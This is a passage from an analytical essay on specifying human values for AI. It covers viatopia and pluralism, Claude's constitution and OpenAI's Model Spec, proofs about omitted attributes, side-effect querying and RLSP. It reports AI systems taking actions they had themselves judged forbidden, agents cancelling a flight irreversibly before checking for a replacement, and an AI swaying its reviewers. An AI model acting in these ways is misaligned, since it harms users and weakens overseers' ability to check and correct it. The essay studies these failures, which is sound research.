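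An AI whose only goal is to seek truths might not share them. People who want a truth-seeking AI often want an honest one too, so designers have to specify honesty as well. Psychologists sometimes deceive the people in their experiments because honesty would spoil the results, and an AI that valued only its own knowledge could deceive anyone for the same reason.

Alexander recommends starting with an AI that follows orders. Its owner could then order it to be as curious as possible and tell it to stop if it began dissecting people. An AI whose only final goal was curiosity would have no reason to obey.

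## Pluralism and an open future in plans for advanced AI

Several writers and companies want whole societies to keep many futures possible, or to preserve many moral outlooks, while people build AI systems far more capable than today's. These aims appeal partly because people could act on them before agreeing about what is good.

Suppose a peaceful, law-abiding political movement with some support wants everyone to live by its code forever. It would write the code into a constitution and have AI systems enforce it, so that no later generation could change it. Anyone who wants to keep the future open has to decide whether this outcome should remain possible.

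### A society that hasn't chosen its destination

The philosopher William MacAskill coined the word "viatopia" for a society that can guide itself towards a nearly best future, whatever that turns out to be. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) compares it to a teenager who doesn't know what to do in life but knows that a good education will keep options open. MacAskill rejects designing an ideal society now, because past utopias look dystopian to later generations. He also thinks solving urgent problems one at a time isn't enough, since superintelligent AI would bring many huge problems at once and people would need some way to rank them.

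MacAskill's list of what viatopia preserves is provisional. It includes things he thinks would help a society whatever its goals, such as material abundance, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. Other items would help the society choose its direction, such as keeping a wide variety of futures possible and arranging public debate so that better arguments win. The list also includes enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

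The list is shorter than a description of a good life, but it still assumes some values. A religious order that prizes poverty might not want material abundance, and people who disagree about what makes an argument good will disagree about which debates are going well. MacAskill prefers such a list because we know so little about what kind of future to aim for. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts the chance that humanity survives this century above 80%, but expects a surviving future to be less than 10% as good as the best feasible one. If the figures were exactly 80% and 10%, removing every threat to survival would gain 2% of the best future's value, while making every surviving future as good as possible would gain 72%. On this view, most of what is at stake depends on what "best" means, and MacAskill thinks we should act as if we had almost no idea what the best future is.

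Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests ways to keep options open. Governments could prevent AI-assisted coups, delay claims to resources in space, slow down AI development at the crucial time and make new institutions expire unless renewed. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years. The countries that founded Intelsat, the first global satellite network, began with interim agreements and started negotiating permanent ones five years later. Beginning with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

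Each of these measures also closes some options. Delaying space settlement frustrates people who want to leave soon, and slowing AI may delay cures. The measures can also conflict. One way to slow AI safely is for a single country to get far enough ahead that it can pause without being overtaken, but a country that far ahead might become an autocracy. MacAskill expects many of the ideas to prove misguided or even harmful.

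The essay also argues for AI with good methods of moral reflection over AI with fixed moral views. A somewhat mistaken method might correct itself, while an AI with somewhat mistaken values would probably try to keep them. MacAskill doubts that companies will build AI that does its own moral reflection, because they want models whose moral judgements are predictable and uncontroversial.

### A constitution that nobody can repeal

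A society on course for viatopia could let the movement hold meetings and win converts, but it would have a strong reason to refuse the permanent constitution. Unlike most political victories, a win for the movement could never be reversed. If it has a 1% chance of winning in each generation, the chance that it has won after 100 generations is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A society that allows its future to be permanently closed off is therefore likely to see that happen eventually, unless the risk keeps falling.

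This argument looks neutral because it doesn't mention what is in the movement's code, but it applies equally to a permanent ban on slavery, which also takes a choice away from every later generation. Most people would welcome that ban. Anyone who permits the ban but refuses the constitution has to judge which choices are worth keeping, just as somebody had to say what mattered about the bucket of water.

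Making every rule temporary still requires a value judgement. If the rule against permanent constitutions expires after 20 years, a movement that wants a permanent constitution can try to defeat the rule at the next renewal. If the rule never expires, the society has made one permanent settlement to prevent others. A compromise would be to allow a permanent constitution only after large majorities approve it in several votes, years apart. Each extra vote makes a permanent constitution less likely but gives earlier generations more power over later ones, and the aim of keeping the future open doesn't determine how many votes are enough.

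### Living with disagreement

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would agree on a single ethics, which they think much alignment research implicitly assumes. They would rather treat disagreement as permanent and ask how people can live together. Borrowing an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty, they describe society as a patchwork quilt of communities held together by laws, customs and habits of compromise.

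On this approach, an AI should behave appropriately for its setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be unacceptable from a technical support assistant, even if both run on the same model. Leibo and colleagues propose four principles:

- AI systems should have plenty of information about the situation they are in.
- Communities should shape the norms of the AI they use, within limits set by the wider society.
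- AI systems should keep learning from approval and disapproval.
- Users, app developers, platforms and regulators should share decisions about what is appropriate.

They want to preserve peaceful coexistence between communities that go on disagreeing. Many overlapping authorities decide what counts, and they mainly exclude any group, or any alliance of people and AI systems, that becomes powerful enough to dominate the rest. They also say that people can still condemn extreme acts such as war crimes, so their approach doesn't mean "anything goes".

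The movement could therefore run its own villages with its own AI, but it couldn't impose its code on everyone else. This seems sensible for adults, but letting a community shape its AI might also mean letting it keep children from hearing about any other way of life, and the wider society might forbid that. The four principles don't determine whether the community or the wider society should prevail.

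Leibo and colleagues give the best argument against treating their own rule as neutral. They hold that supposedly neutral principles always import assumptions from a particular moral tradition. Even "prevent human extinction", once defined well enough to act on, requires decisions about which parts of human life are essential and what sacrifices are acceptable. The same must be true of "no group may dominate". Leibo and colleagues could accept this, because they defend their framework as a practical way to avoid violence and don't claim it is free of values. That is an honest version of the claim that neutral-seeming objectives depend on human values, and it leaves open how few values such a framework needs.

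### How many people should share power?

Forethought's *The value of moral diversity* uses models to estimate how many people should hold power after AI transforms the economy, if the aim is a nearly best future. The estimate is between 10,000 and a million, as long as these people differ from one another about as much as two randomly chosen living people do.

In one model, resources in space are auctioned. Most people care about our galaxy and its neighbours, so the distant galaxies are cheap. Two rare kinds of people want them. "Bodhisattvas" would fill them with flourishing beings of many kinds, which is assumed to be right. "Rivals" want something incompatible, such as leaving space untouched. If *B* bodhisattvas and *R* rivals share power, the future has *B*/(*B* + *R*) of its possible value, or none if there are no bodhisattvas.

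Suppose one person in 10,000 is a bodhisattva and one in 10,000 is a rival. A small group will probably contain neither, so adding people helps until the group is likely to include at least one of them. After that, the average stays at a half. But a larger group is also more likely to include a "destroyer", someone who would ruin everything if they could. The last column of this table assumes one destroyer per 100,000 people, each able to act alone.

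| People who share power | Average value with no destroyers | Average value with destroyers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 10,000 | 43% | 39% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | almost 0% |

The essay's rough guess is that somewhere between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million people are destroyers. Averaged over that range, adding people helps up to a total of about 10,000 and does harm beyond that. The essay gives this harm less weight than the benefits, on the grounds that one person is rather unlikely to be able to destroy so much.

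Diversity has other benefits in the analysis. Many people might jointly fund something they each value a little. If each person values it a thousandth as much as a private project, a deal in which everyone contributes can be worthwhile once a thousand people join. Powerful people might also think better if they had to argue with equals instead of listening to flatterers. Most of that gain comes from going from one ruler to between ten and a hundred, though it might take up to 10,000 people for someone to champion a rare moral insight. The essay also mentions conflict and coordination failures as downsides of diversity, but the only downside it models is the destroyers.

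These numbers depend on guesses that could be wrong by factors of thousands. The essay acknowledges that counting people is also a poor way to measure diversity when they are alike, and a small group that seizes power would probably share a background. The models also leave out the unfairness of concentrated power. Overall, the author guesses that the best amount of diversity is higher than the models suggest.

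In this analysis, "correct" means the morality that the author would endorse on reflection. The author therefore decides what counts as value, and diversity is a means to it. A rival who used the same formula would swap the labels and count a galaxy full of happy beings as a loss. But the rival would reach the same advice about how many people should share power, because the chance of including at least one bodhisattva rises with the size of the group in exactly the same way as the chance of including at least one rival. Both could support sharing power among 10,000 people in the hope of getting what they want.

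The movement adds to moral diversity until it can impose its code, after which everyone else has reason to treat it as a destroyer. The essay suggests that other powerful people could protect themselves by demanding verifiable commitments before letting anyone leave the solar system. The movement's members would keep their views and share of power but lose the means to make their code permanent.

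### What companies tell their models

AI companies already have to write such aims down as guidance. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training. It argues that humanity needn't get everything right in the transition to powerful AI but must avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". Applying either word requires a judgement. For example, few people would call a permanent end to slavery a mistake, even though it would be irrecoverable.

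In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues want Claude to have good judgement, real care for people and a few firm rules, rather than a fixed set of correct values. When its priorities conflict, Claude should generally put safety, meaning not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI, before its broader ethics. They give oversight this priority because training is imperfect, so a model might have bad values without anyone having noticed. The constitution therefore mainly protects people's ability to find and correct mistakes in AI.

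That ability is easier to describe than everything people care about, but the description still contains value-laden words. For example, Claude shouldn't resist "appropriately sanctioned" people who tell it to stop. If the movement's supporters took over a data centre and ordered an AI there to enforce their code, the AI would need some idea of legitimate authority to decide whether they qualified.

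Under the constitution, Claude should also respect a user's right to make decisions "within their own life and purview", which gives it some guidance about the movement. A woman who joins a religious order and promises lifelong obedience gives up choices of her own, while the movement would give up other people's. Most liberals find that distinction natural, but the movement's members might not, because they think they should have a say in how their neighbours live.

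OpenAI's guidance mentions choice more directly. In October 2026, OpenAI announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it had reorganized its Model Spec around five values, so that models could use good judgement where their instructions run out. One value, human agency, means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The others are harm minimization, honesty and transparency, care, and faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation.

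Suppose a member of the movement asks a model to improve a speech. Helping strengthens this person's ability to act, but if the speech persuades enough voters, everyone will lose the ability to choose. The definition doesn't settle whose agency comes first, the same problem as with the bystander in the corridor but on a much larger scale. A model could reasonably help with the speech, because persuasion leaves people free to refuse, but decline to help build the system of enforcement. In doing so, it would rely on the Spec's other values, including care for the people affected. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the document's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

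Companies decide what most of these words mean. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers direct their applications. Users direct the model within the limits set by OpenAI and the developer. Anthropic treats its constitution as the final authority on its vision for Claude, but expects to revise the document. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI said it didn't want AI's benefits or control "concentrated in the hands of a few". But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill pointed out that a handful of companies currently decide how AI systems use their discretion, and that only a few people in each company do most of this work.

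### Accepting a procedure for different reasons

A defender of these plans can answer that people only need to accept the same procedure, not agree about values, and that each can accept it for a different reason. A devout Catholic may support religious freedom because she thinks faith is worthless unless it is free, an atheist because he wants to be left alone, and a shopkeeper because religious wars are bad for trade. The philosopher John Rawls called this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus. MacAskill expressed a similar hope in earlier work, according to Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*. It quotes a passage where people with different visions of a good society trade and cooperate until the result is good enough for everyone.

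This defence is strong because it explains how an aim can depend on values without depending on any one person's values. It also describes how many societies already work. As Leibo and colleagues point out, people obey laws they dislike because they respect the court, fear punishment, benefit from the system or have got used to it.

Such an agreement should hold when each group prefers an open society to its chances in a fight for permanent control. Suppose three equally strong groups each score their own permanent victory at 1, a rival's at 0, and an open society, in which nobody wins for good, at 0.6. Fighting gives each group a one-in-three chance of winning, worth about 0.33, so all three prefer the open society even though they agree about nothing else.

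If one group becomes strong enough to have a 70% chance of winning, fighting is worth 0.7 to it and it has a reason to leave the agreement. Rawls worried about this kind of truce, which lasts only as long as the balance of power, and wanted citizens to support fair institutions on moral grounds as well. Even with the same strength as the others, the movement would refuse the agreement if it scored the open society at only 0.2, because a one-in-three chance of making its code permanent would be worth more.

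The designers of such an agreement therefore need some information about values. They need to know that most groups would much rather live alongside their rivals than risk losing to them, but not what any group believes about God, family life or distant galaxies. This supports the dependence claim, and it is evidence against the equivalence claim for procedures of this kind.

### Whose agreement, and who turns it into a measure

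People who agree on what an AI should do must still build that agreement into the system. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that an AI is only ever aligned relative to particular people, so a system can suit its developers and users while harming others it affects. LaCroix discusses a proposal by Iason Gabriel and Geoff Keeling that an AI could count as aligned if its objectives came from a fair process, even if people still disagreed about values. LaCroix thinks this would reduce conflict over who has authority, but the objective may still not accurately represent what people agreed on, and they may still be unable to check what the system is doing.

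LaCroix's example of predictive policing shows both failures. A whole city might agree that it wants less crime. But software can't observe future crime, so it learns from past arrests, which partly reflect where the police have patrolled. It then sends more officers to the same streets, where they make more arrests. Residents who can't inspect the system have trouble proving what went wrong.

An agreement to keep the future open could fail in the same way. Suppose all the groups vote for an AI with this aim, and engineers then give it a list of a hundred economic systems and two forms of religious life. If each item counts equally, the AI will protect economic variety first. The vote was fair, but it didn't settle the weights, and most voters will never see the list. A better procedure could include publishing the list and letting people challenge it. LaCroix recommends institutions of this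 sort, including audits, public consultation and ways to contest decisions. But he doubts that real institutions can be completely fair, since people with more power, expertise or information will have more influence.

LaCroix also expects alignment to get harder as AI systems become more general, are used in more settings and affect more varied groups of people. LaCroix presents this as a structural claim, not a theorem, and supports it with examples rather than measurements. AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding program, was relatively easy to align because it had a precise task and affected few people directly. An AI that kept a whole civilisation's options open would be at the opposite extreme. It would affect people who haven't been born yet and so can't be asked whether they accept the procedure.

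LaCroix's argument shows that agreeing on a fair procedure is only part of what is needed, and that an AI can't serve everyone equally. It doesn't show that fair procedures fail. If a society rejects a permanent constitution, its AI will be misaligned from the point of view of the movement that wanted one, even if the vote was fair.

### Can a state be neutral?

Political philosophers have long argued about whether a state can be neutral between different ideas of a good life. Hardly anyone thinks its policies can affect every way of life equally, and Rawls accepted that this kind of neutrality is impracticable. For example, if schools teach all children about their legal rights, a closed religious community will find it harder to keep its members. A more modest idea is that the state should be neutral in its reasons, which means it shouldn't justify a law by claiming that one way of life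 is better than another.

The rule against permanent constitutions seems to pass this test. It applies to every code, including a liberal one, and the state can defend it without calling the movement's way of life bad. But the rule depends on the assumption that being able to change course is worth more than living by the right code for ever. The movement's members deny this, and they may think it cruel to leave their grandchildren free to go wrong.

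Rawls didn't claim to satisfy them, because he sought an overlapping consensus only among "reasonable" outlooks, those whose followers are willing to live on fair terms with people who disagree. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he argued that a just society should tolerate even the intolerant until they seriously threaten everyone's liberty. On that view, the movement may publish, recruit and stand for election, but the state may stop it from making its code permanent. John Stuart Mill argued similarly in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be free to sell themselves into slavery, because the sale would end the freedom that justified letting them choose. The movement's plan is harder to defend than such a sale, since most of the people it would bind never agreed to it.

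In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz rejected the search for neutrality. He argued that people need a range of worthwhile options to run their own lives, that adding an evil option does not make anyone more autonomous, and that a government may favour good options over bad ones. On this view, excluding the movement's constitution would need no neutral justification, but keeping the future open would require a judgement about which futures are worth having.

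An AI's designers could need to specify much less about human values if they followed Rawls. They could prohibit permanent rule by any one group and leave questions such as religion and family life to later generations. They would still need a list of permanent changes that people would welcome, such as the end of slavery, and a way to add to the list. People who disagree about most things might agree on a short list, but they would probably disagree about harder cases, such as whether to settle other galaxies or give AI systems legal rights.

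## What partial knowledge of values can secure

A short list of changes to forbid and changes to welcome leaves out most of what people care about. Whether such a list is safe to give an AI depends on what the AI does to everything the list omits.

### A theorem about omissions

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this question mathematically. In the model, the world has several attributes, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so increasing one attribute eventually requires reducing another. The designers include only some of the attributes in a robot's objective, and the robot maximizes that objective.

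Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot will eventually push the total value of the world, as people judge it, below any given level. This result requires the good states to be bounded, so that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. It also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to reduce the total value that much.

The proof starts from the state that the robot scores highest among all those at or above a given level of value. From there, the robot could raise its score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources to increase one that its score includes. No state at or above that level scores higher than the starting state, so the new state must be below it. A robot that raises its score as far as possible will therefore end up below any given level, however it searches for better plans.

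In the paper's example, a company that runs a system for recommending posts cares about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but it tells the system only about revenue and engagement. Total value rises at first, levels off, and then falls below where it began, so a brief test would have shown an improvement. The same thing happens when the company specifies any other pair of attributes.

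### Four attributes and sixty spare units

A smaller example shows how much the outcome depends on what people lose. Suppose four attributes have 10 units of resources each, and another 60 units are spare. The value of the world is the sum of the square roots of the four amounts, so each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. At the start the value is 4 × √10, or about 12.6.

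A robot that knows about only two of the four attributes takes everything from the other two and ends with 50 units in each attribute it knows about, for a value of 2 × √50, or 14.1. If it has to leave 10 units in each of the other two, it can put 40 into each attribute it knows about, and the value is 19.0. With full knowledge, it would put 25 units into each of the four and reach 20.

The last column of the table shows what happens if value is the sum of the natural logarithms instead.

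| What the robot does | Final amounts | Value with square roots | Value with logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 12.6 | 9.2 |
| Raises two attributes and strips the others | 50, 50, 0, 0 | 14.1 | falls without limit |
| Raises two attributes and leaves the others alone | 40, 40, 10, 10 | 19.0 | 12.0 |
| Raises all four | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 20.0 | 12.9 |

With square roots, losing an attribute completely lowers the total value by only a limited amount, and the total rises gradually as the robot knows about more attributes. A robot that knows about one attribute achieves a total of 10, which is worse than doing nothing. The total is 14.1 with two attributes and 17.3 with three. With logarithms, the value falls without limit as any attribute approaches zero, so a robot that knows about three attributes out of four can still do unlimited damage. The claim that an almost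 complete description of human values may be nearly worthless is therefore true of things people can't do without, such as breathable air, but not of things they would merely miss.

### Leaving the rest alone

In one of the two remedies that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider, the robot keeps every attribute it hasn't been told to raise at its starting level. Any gain in its score is then a real gain for people. In the example with square roots, this robot achieves 86% of the improvement that full knowledge would allow, without being told how much the two attributes it holds fixed are worth.

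But the robot can't hold an attribute fixed unless it knows that the attribute exists and can tell when it changes. Designers could try to avoid listing the attributes by telling the robot to change as little as possible overall, but they would then have to decide how to measure change, which would raise the same difficulties as reversibility. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that it is hard to make a robot avoid affecting a set of attributes that is probably large and unknown.

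A list of attributes is still much less than a full specification of values, so Armstrong's "some but not all" is correct, at least in this model.

### Changing the instructions along the way

The other remedy is for people to keep changing the robot's objective. This fails if the robot is wasteful enough, because it might destroy much of an attribute its objective omits for a tiny gain in one it includes, and people would then do best to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the robot always gets as much as it can from the resources it uses. People can then tell it to increase whichever attributes currently add the most value for the resources they take, watch what happens, and choose again before it goes too far. If the steps are small enough, each one makes the world better.

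Combining the two remedies leads to the best outcome, under some further assumptions about the shape of people's preferences. In the example where the robot ended with 40, 40, 10 and 10 units, people now tell it to consider only one large attribute and one small one, and to leave the others unchanged. It evens these out at 25 each, which raises the value from 19.0 to 19.5. Repeating this with the other pair raises the value to 20. At each step, the robot needed information about only two attributes.

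Lawyers and economists are familiar with incomplete contracts. According to *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), people routinely sign contracts that don't cover everything, because a complete contract would be impossible or too expensive to write. They plan to renegotiate when they know more, or they rely on a third party, such as a court, to fill the gaps. The paper recommends that AI researchers likewise assume they usually can't specify a perfect reward, and design systems on that assumption.

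For this to work with an AI, people have to notice what is getting worse, and the AI mustn't stop them from changing its instructions or change the world faster than they can react. It must also delay some actions until it has learned more about what people want. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) proves that if a robot's true aim could be almost anything and it has no way of learning more, then in the worst case it loses at least half of the value it could have got. For example, a robot that has to go through one of two doors without knowing which its owner wants can do no better than toss a coin, and being told later doesn't help if the door has already locked behind it.

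### Asking which things may change

People could supply the missing knowledge by answering questions, but few would want to answer one about every object in the house. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes how a robot could choose which questions to ask. The robot starts with a list of features of its surroundings, such as whether each door is open. It knows that it may change some of them and must not change others, and it treats the rest as forbidden until its user says otherwise.

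In their example, the robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route would dirty a carpet. Other routes go through a closed door, and the faster ones also require moving one of two boxes. No sensible route would disturb a second door or a third box, so the robot needn't ask about those. It also has no reason to ask about the first two boxes if it may not open the closed door. From the remaining questions, it picks the few that minimize its worst-case regret, which is how far it could fall short of the result it would have achieved by asking the best questions.

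In tests on 1,500 simulated rooms, each with ten carpets in random places, the method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and found them faster. Its advantage over a simpler method was largest when the robot could ask about only a few of the carpets that might matter. When it could ask about nearly all of them, even random questions worked well.

The 2018 method assumed that the robot already had a safe way to do its job and wanted a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), by the same researchers, dropped this assumption. Suppose there are two routes to the switch. Both cross the hall carpet, but one also requires opening a door and the other moving a box. There is a 50% chance that the user will allow a dirty carpet, and a 60% chance each for the door and the box. If the robot asks about the carpet first, it needs 1.7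 questions on average to find a safe route or learn that there isn't one, because a "no" rules out both routes. If it always asks first about whatever is most likely to get a "yes", starting with the door, it needs 2.24. In small simulated rooms, the researchers' method asked nearly as few questions as the best possible strategy.

An older result suggests that a program can sometimes plan well after learning only a small part of what a user values. In *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012), a program could ask about the rewards for 1,000 combinations of situation and action. It asked nothing about most of them and up to eight questions about a few that strongly affected its plans. This almost eliminated its possible regret. The result is good evidence against the equivalence claim for tasks of this kind, since the program could choose well without learning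 most of the user's preferences.

These methods are limited in an important way, because the robot can ask about a carpet only if somebody has put carpets on the list. In Armstrong's example, it could ask whether it may spill the bucket, and the widow would say no. The question wouldn't help if her neighbour answered instead, or if the list recorded only how full the bucket was. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the robot can predict every change it will make and that the answers don't depend on one another, though in a real house they often do. Someone may be happy for the robot to leave the inside doors open only if the front door is shut, because otherwise the cat will get out.

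### Reading preferences from a room

A robot might also learn something about what people value without asking them, because people have already arranged the world to suit themselves. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into RLSP, the method Krakovna mentioned in the discussion of the bucket.

Suppose Alice has crossed her living room ten times and half of the possible routes go over a vase. If she didn't care about the vase and chose her routes at random, it would have about a one in a thousand chance of surviving. The robot finds the vase whole, so Alice probably cares about it. RLSP makes this kind of inference for every feature at once. For each set of preferences Alice might have, it calculates how likely she would have been to leave the room as it is now, and it chooses the preferences that make this most likely.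 The robot then adds those preferences to its assigned task.

Shah and colleagues compared RLSP with relative reachability and other methods in a handful of gridworlds:

| What people wanted | RLSP | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|
| Don't break the vase in the middle of the room | succeeded | succeeded |
| Don't step on the toy train | succeeded | succeeded |
| Pick apples, as Alice has been doing, without being told to | succeeded | failed |
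| Use a battery to keep the train running, without being told to | succeeded | failed |
| Don't break a vase that was never near Alice's route | failed | succeeded |

The battery test shows that a neutral penalty lacks information about which losses a person will accept. Relative reachability counts using up a battery as a loss because it can't be undone. RLSP inferred that Alice was willing to use up a battery to keep the train running, because one battery was gone and the train was still running. It also wrongly inferred that she disliked batteries, since someone who wanted to get rid of them would have left the same evidence. The mistake did no harm here, but it might in a house where she was saving the last battery for a smoke alarm.

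RLSP broke the distant vase because Alice had never had a reason to avoid it, so its survival was no evidence of her preferences. When the robot wasn't given her starting position, its inference included routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it left the vase intact. A designer could also combine RLSP with the penalty, which would protect things that nobody has yet had reason to protect.

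The researchers gave the robot a list of features and complete knowledge of how its world worked. They point out that the state of the world shows only the preferences people have acted on. People want oxygen in the air, but it would be there even if nobody cared, so RLSP wouldn't learn this preference. They think this matters little for household robots but could matter for more capable AI. A powerful AI could change things people have never had to maintain, and it would find no evidence of what people want for them.

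In *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), Lindner, Shah and colleagues removed some of these restrictions. Their system learned its own features, along with a model that runs events backwards to guess what people must have done. It could reproduce a skill in a simulated robot after seeing a single snapshot of it being performed. The approach can therefore work outside gridworlds, though a snapshot of a robot in motion is much simpler than the state of a family's home.

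### Letting an impact measure choose the questions

Both methods depend on a list of features. A neutral measure of impact could help find what the list missed. Arbital suggests that the AI use such a measure to identify the large side effects of its plan, which its operators would then judge. For a plan to cure cancer, the operators would approve the effects that come with any cure, such as a larger population and lower incomes for hospitals, and reject any attempt to cancel them out. The measure wouldn't have to distinguish good effects from bad ones, because the operators would.

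This is a sensible division of labour, and it requires less of the measure than an impact penalty does. If the measure wrongly rates a harmless effect as large, the operators lose a minute, but the AI can still do its job. However, the measure has to place every effect that people would consider large near the top of the list. It would probably rank replicating machines in pink paint that high, but probably not a bucket of bath water or a breakfast chosen to change somebody's vote.

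Arbital also warns that an AI with a reason to want its plans approved may try to influence its reviewers, for instance by getting them to exempt an effect they haven't understood. Arbital doesn't report any attempt to use the method, so it is unclear how long the lists would be or how carefully people would read them.

### Have language models made this knowledge cheap?

Most of these proposals date from before 2022, when a robot had to learn from scratch that people mind broken vases. Any leading language model now has this information and could also list many features that matter in a living room. Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* argues that the complexity of human values shows only that an AI has to learn them, because nobody could write them all down by hand. Language models have learned a great deal about human values from text.

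Some theorists want more than an ordinary person's judgement, such as an account of what people would value after long reflection. Barnett regards that as an ideal to hope for, not the minimum needed to avoid disaster. Ordinary judgement seems the right standard for a safeguard, because an ordinary person checking a robot's plans would notice the poison, the broken vase and the cat at the open door.

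Language models have made general facts about human values easy to obtain, but text mostly lacks the facts about one person's life, which still have to come from that person. A model can learn from text that people treasure things that belonged to the dead, but not that the water in a particular bucket is from the last bath its owner's late husband took. So a language model is perhaps most useful for thinking of questions, such as why someone has kept an ordinary bucket of water in an odd place for months.

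An AI can know what people value without acting on it. Barnett reports that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has replied that getting an AI to care about those values was always the hard part. Barnett answers that MIRI's researchers used to treat stating the values as a serious difficulty too. If so, one of the two problems, stating the values, has become much easier.

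### Judging an action wrong and choosing it anyway

*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found cases where a model correctly judged that an action should be blocked but still preferred to take it. The experiment gave three open models, from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, the same situations in two forms. In one, the model judged whether to allow or block a proposed action. In the other, it chose its next action from several options. The tests focused on actions that were possible but broke a stated rule, such as one about consent or access to data.

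One possible explanation is that the model loses track of the rule when it turns from judging to acting. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell allowed from forbidden cases using the model's internal activity while it was judging, then applied it to the activity while the model was choosing. At its best, the classifier correctly ranked a random pair of one allowed and one forbidden case 76% to 88% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that much of the information separating allowed from forbidden cases was still present while the model was choosing.

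The researchers then altered the models' internal activity directly. A change that strongly pushed a model towards the judgement "block" barely affected what it preferred to do. At the standard strength, it had only 1% to 4% of the effect of a change designed to influence the choice itself. Chen and colleagues conclude that making a model better at recognizing unsafe actions may not be enough to stop it from taking them.

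The models were fairly small, and the experiment measured which option they rated highest rather than what they did in real use. But it is direct evidence for the reply Barnett describes. It also suggests a partial remedy. Software outside the model could refuse to carry out any action that a model has judged should be blocked, even if the acting model rates that action highest. This would not make the judgements more accurate, and a capable agent might look for harmful actions that the judge mistakenly allows.

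Larger models also have trouble abstaining when they should. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 leading models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated workplaces. In each pair, the agent should go ahead with one task, while the other has a single change, such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence, that means it should refuse or ask. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pairs right, and one that acts at random gets at most a quarter. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and 13 of the 17 models scored below 50%. Models that were better at completing tasks were not reliably better at abstaining when they should.

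Some agents noticed the problem only after doing something they couldn't undo. When a user asked to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure, agents cancelled first. They then found no suitable seat and told the user, who no longer had a flight.

These scores don't measure how often agents do irreversible damage, because half of the tasks asked only for information and an agent also lost the pair if it was too cautious. The tests used models available by May 2026, so they don't show what newer ones would do. The flight example does show that more knowledge of values wouldn't necessarily have helped. Any of these models could have said that travellers don't want to be stranded. The agents needed to look for a seat before cancelling, which a neutral rule to check before any irreversible action would have required.

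### Is a complete specification possible at all?

If nobody can ever specify human values completely, every specification is partial and the only choice is which parts to include. Two papers from 2025 argue for this.

Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, presents the argument as a theorem about information:

*I*(*O*; *I*) < *H*(*O*)

Here *O* is the true division of situations into harmful and harmless. *H*(*O*) is its entropy, the number of bits needed to determine whether a situation is harmful. The left side is the number of those bits that a system's specification provides. According to the theorem, this is always less than *H*(*O*). The proof is that true harm is external to the system and so must contain information that the system lacks.

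This argument assumes its conclusion. A photocopy is external to the original page but can still hold all of its text. A specification of harm could likewise be complete, unless there is a further reason why it must fall short. Young compares a specification to a map, which never contains everything about the territory. But a map only has to record what its purpose requires. A list of a building's locked rooms can be complete without including the colour of the doors.

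Young also proposes dividing the left side by the right to score how well a system is aligned. This score could mislead, because it gives common mistakes more weight than rare ones, regardless of how serious the mistakes are. In the logarithm example, the robot that knew about three of the four attributes had most of the relevant information but could still do unlimited damage.

The paper is more convincing about disagreement. A medical team can treat either five people with moderate injuries or one person with a severe injury. People disagree about which choice does less harm, and no amount of data about the patients will settle the question. If there is no single correct answer, a complete specification has nothing to match. This argument does not apply to the many cases in which people do agree, such as poisoning the patients.

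*The Specification Trap* draws on three older problems in philosophy. First, what people choose doesn't establish what they ought to choose, since a person may choose from conviction, on a whim or by mistake. Second, human values conflict, and the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that some of them, such as liberty and equality, can't be measured on a common scale. Third, the meaning of values changes as AI changes the world. When training begins, nobody may need to distinguish a clear explanation from one that describes how a model reached its answer, but a model trained to be "transparent" may learn to give only the first kind.

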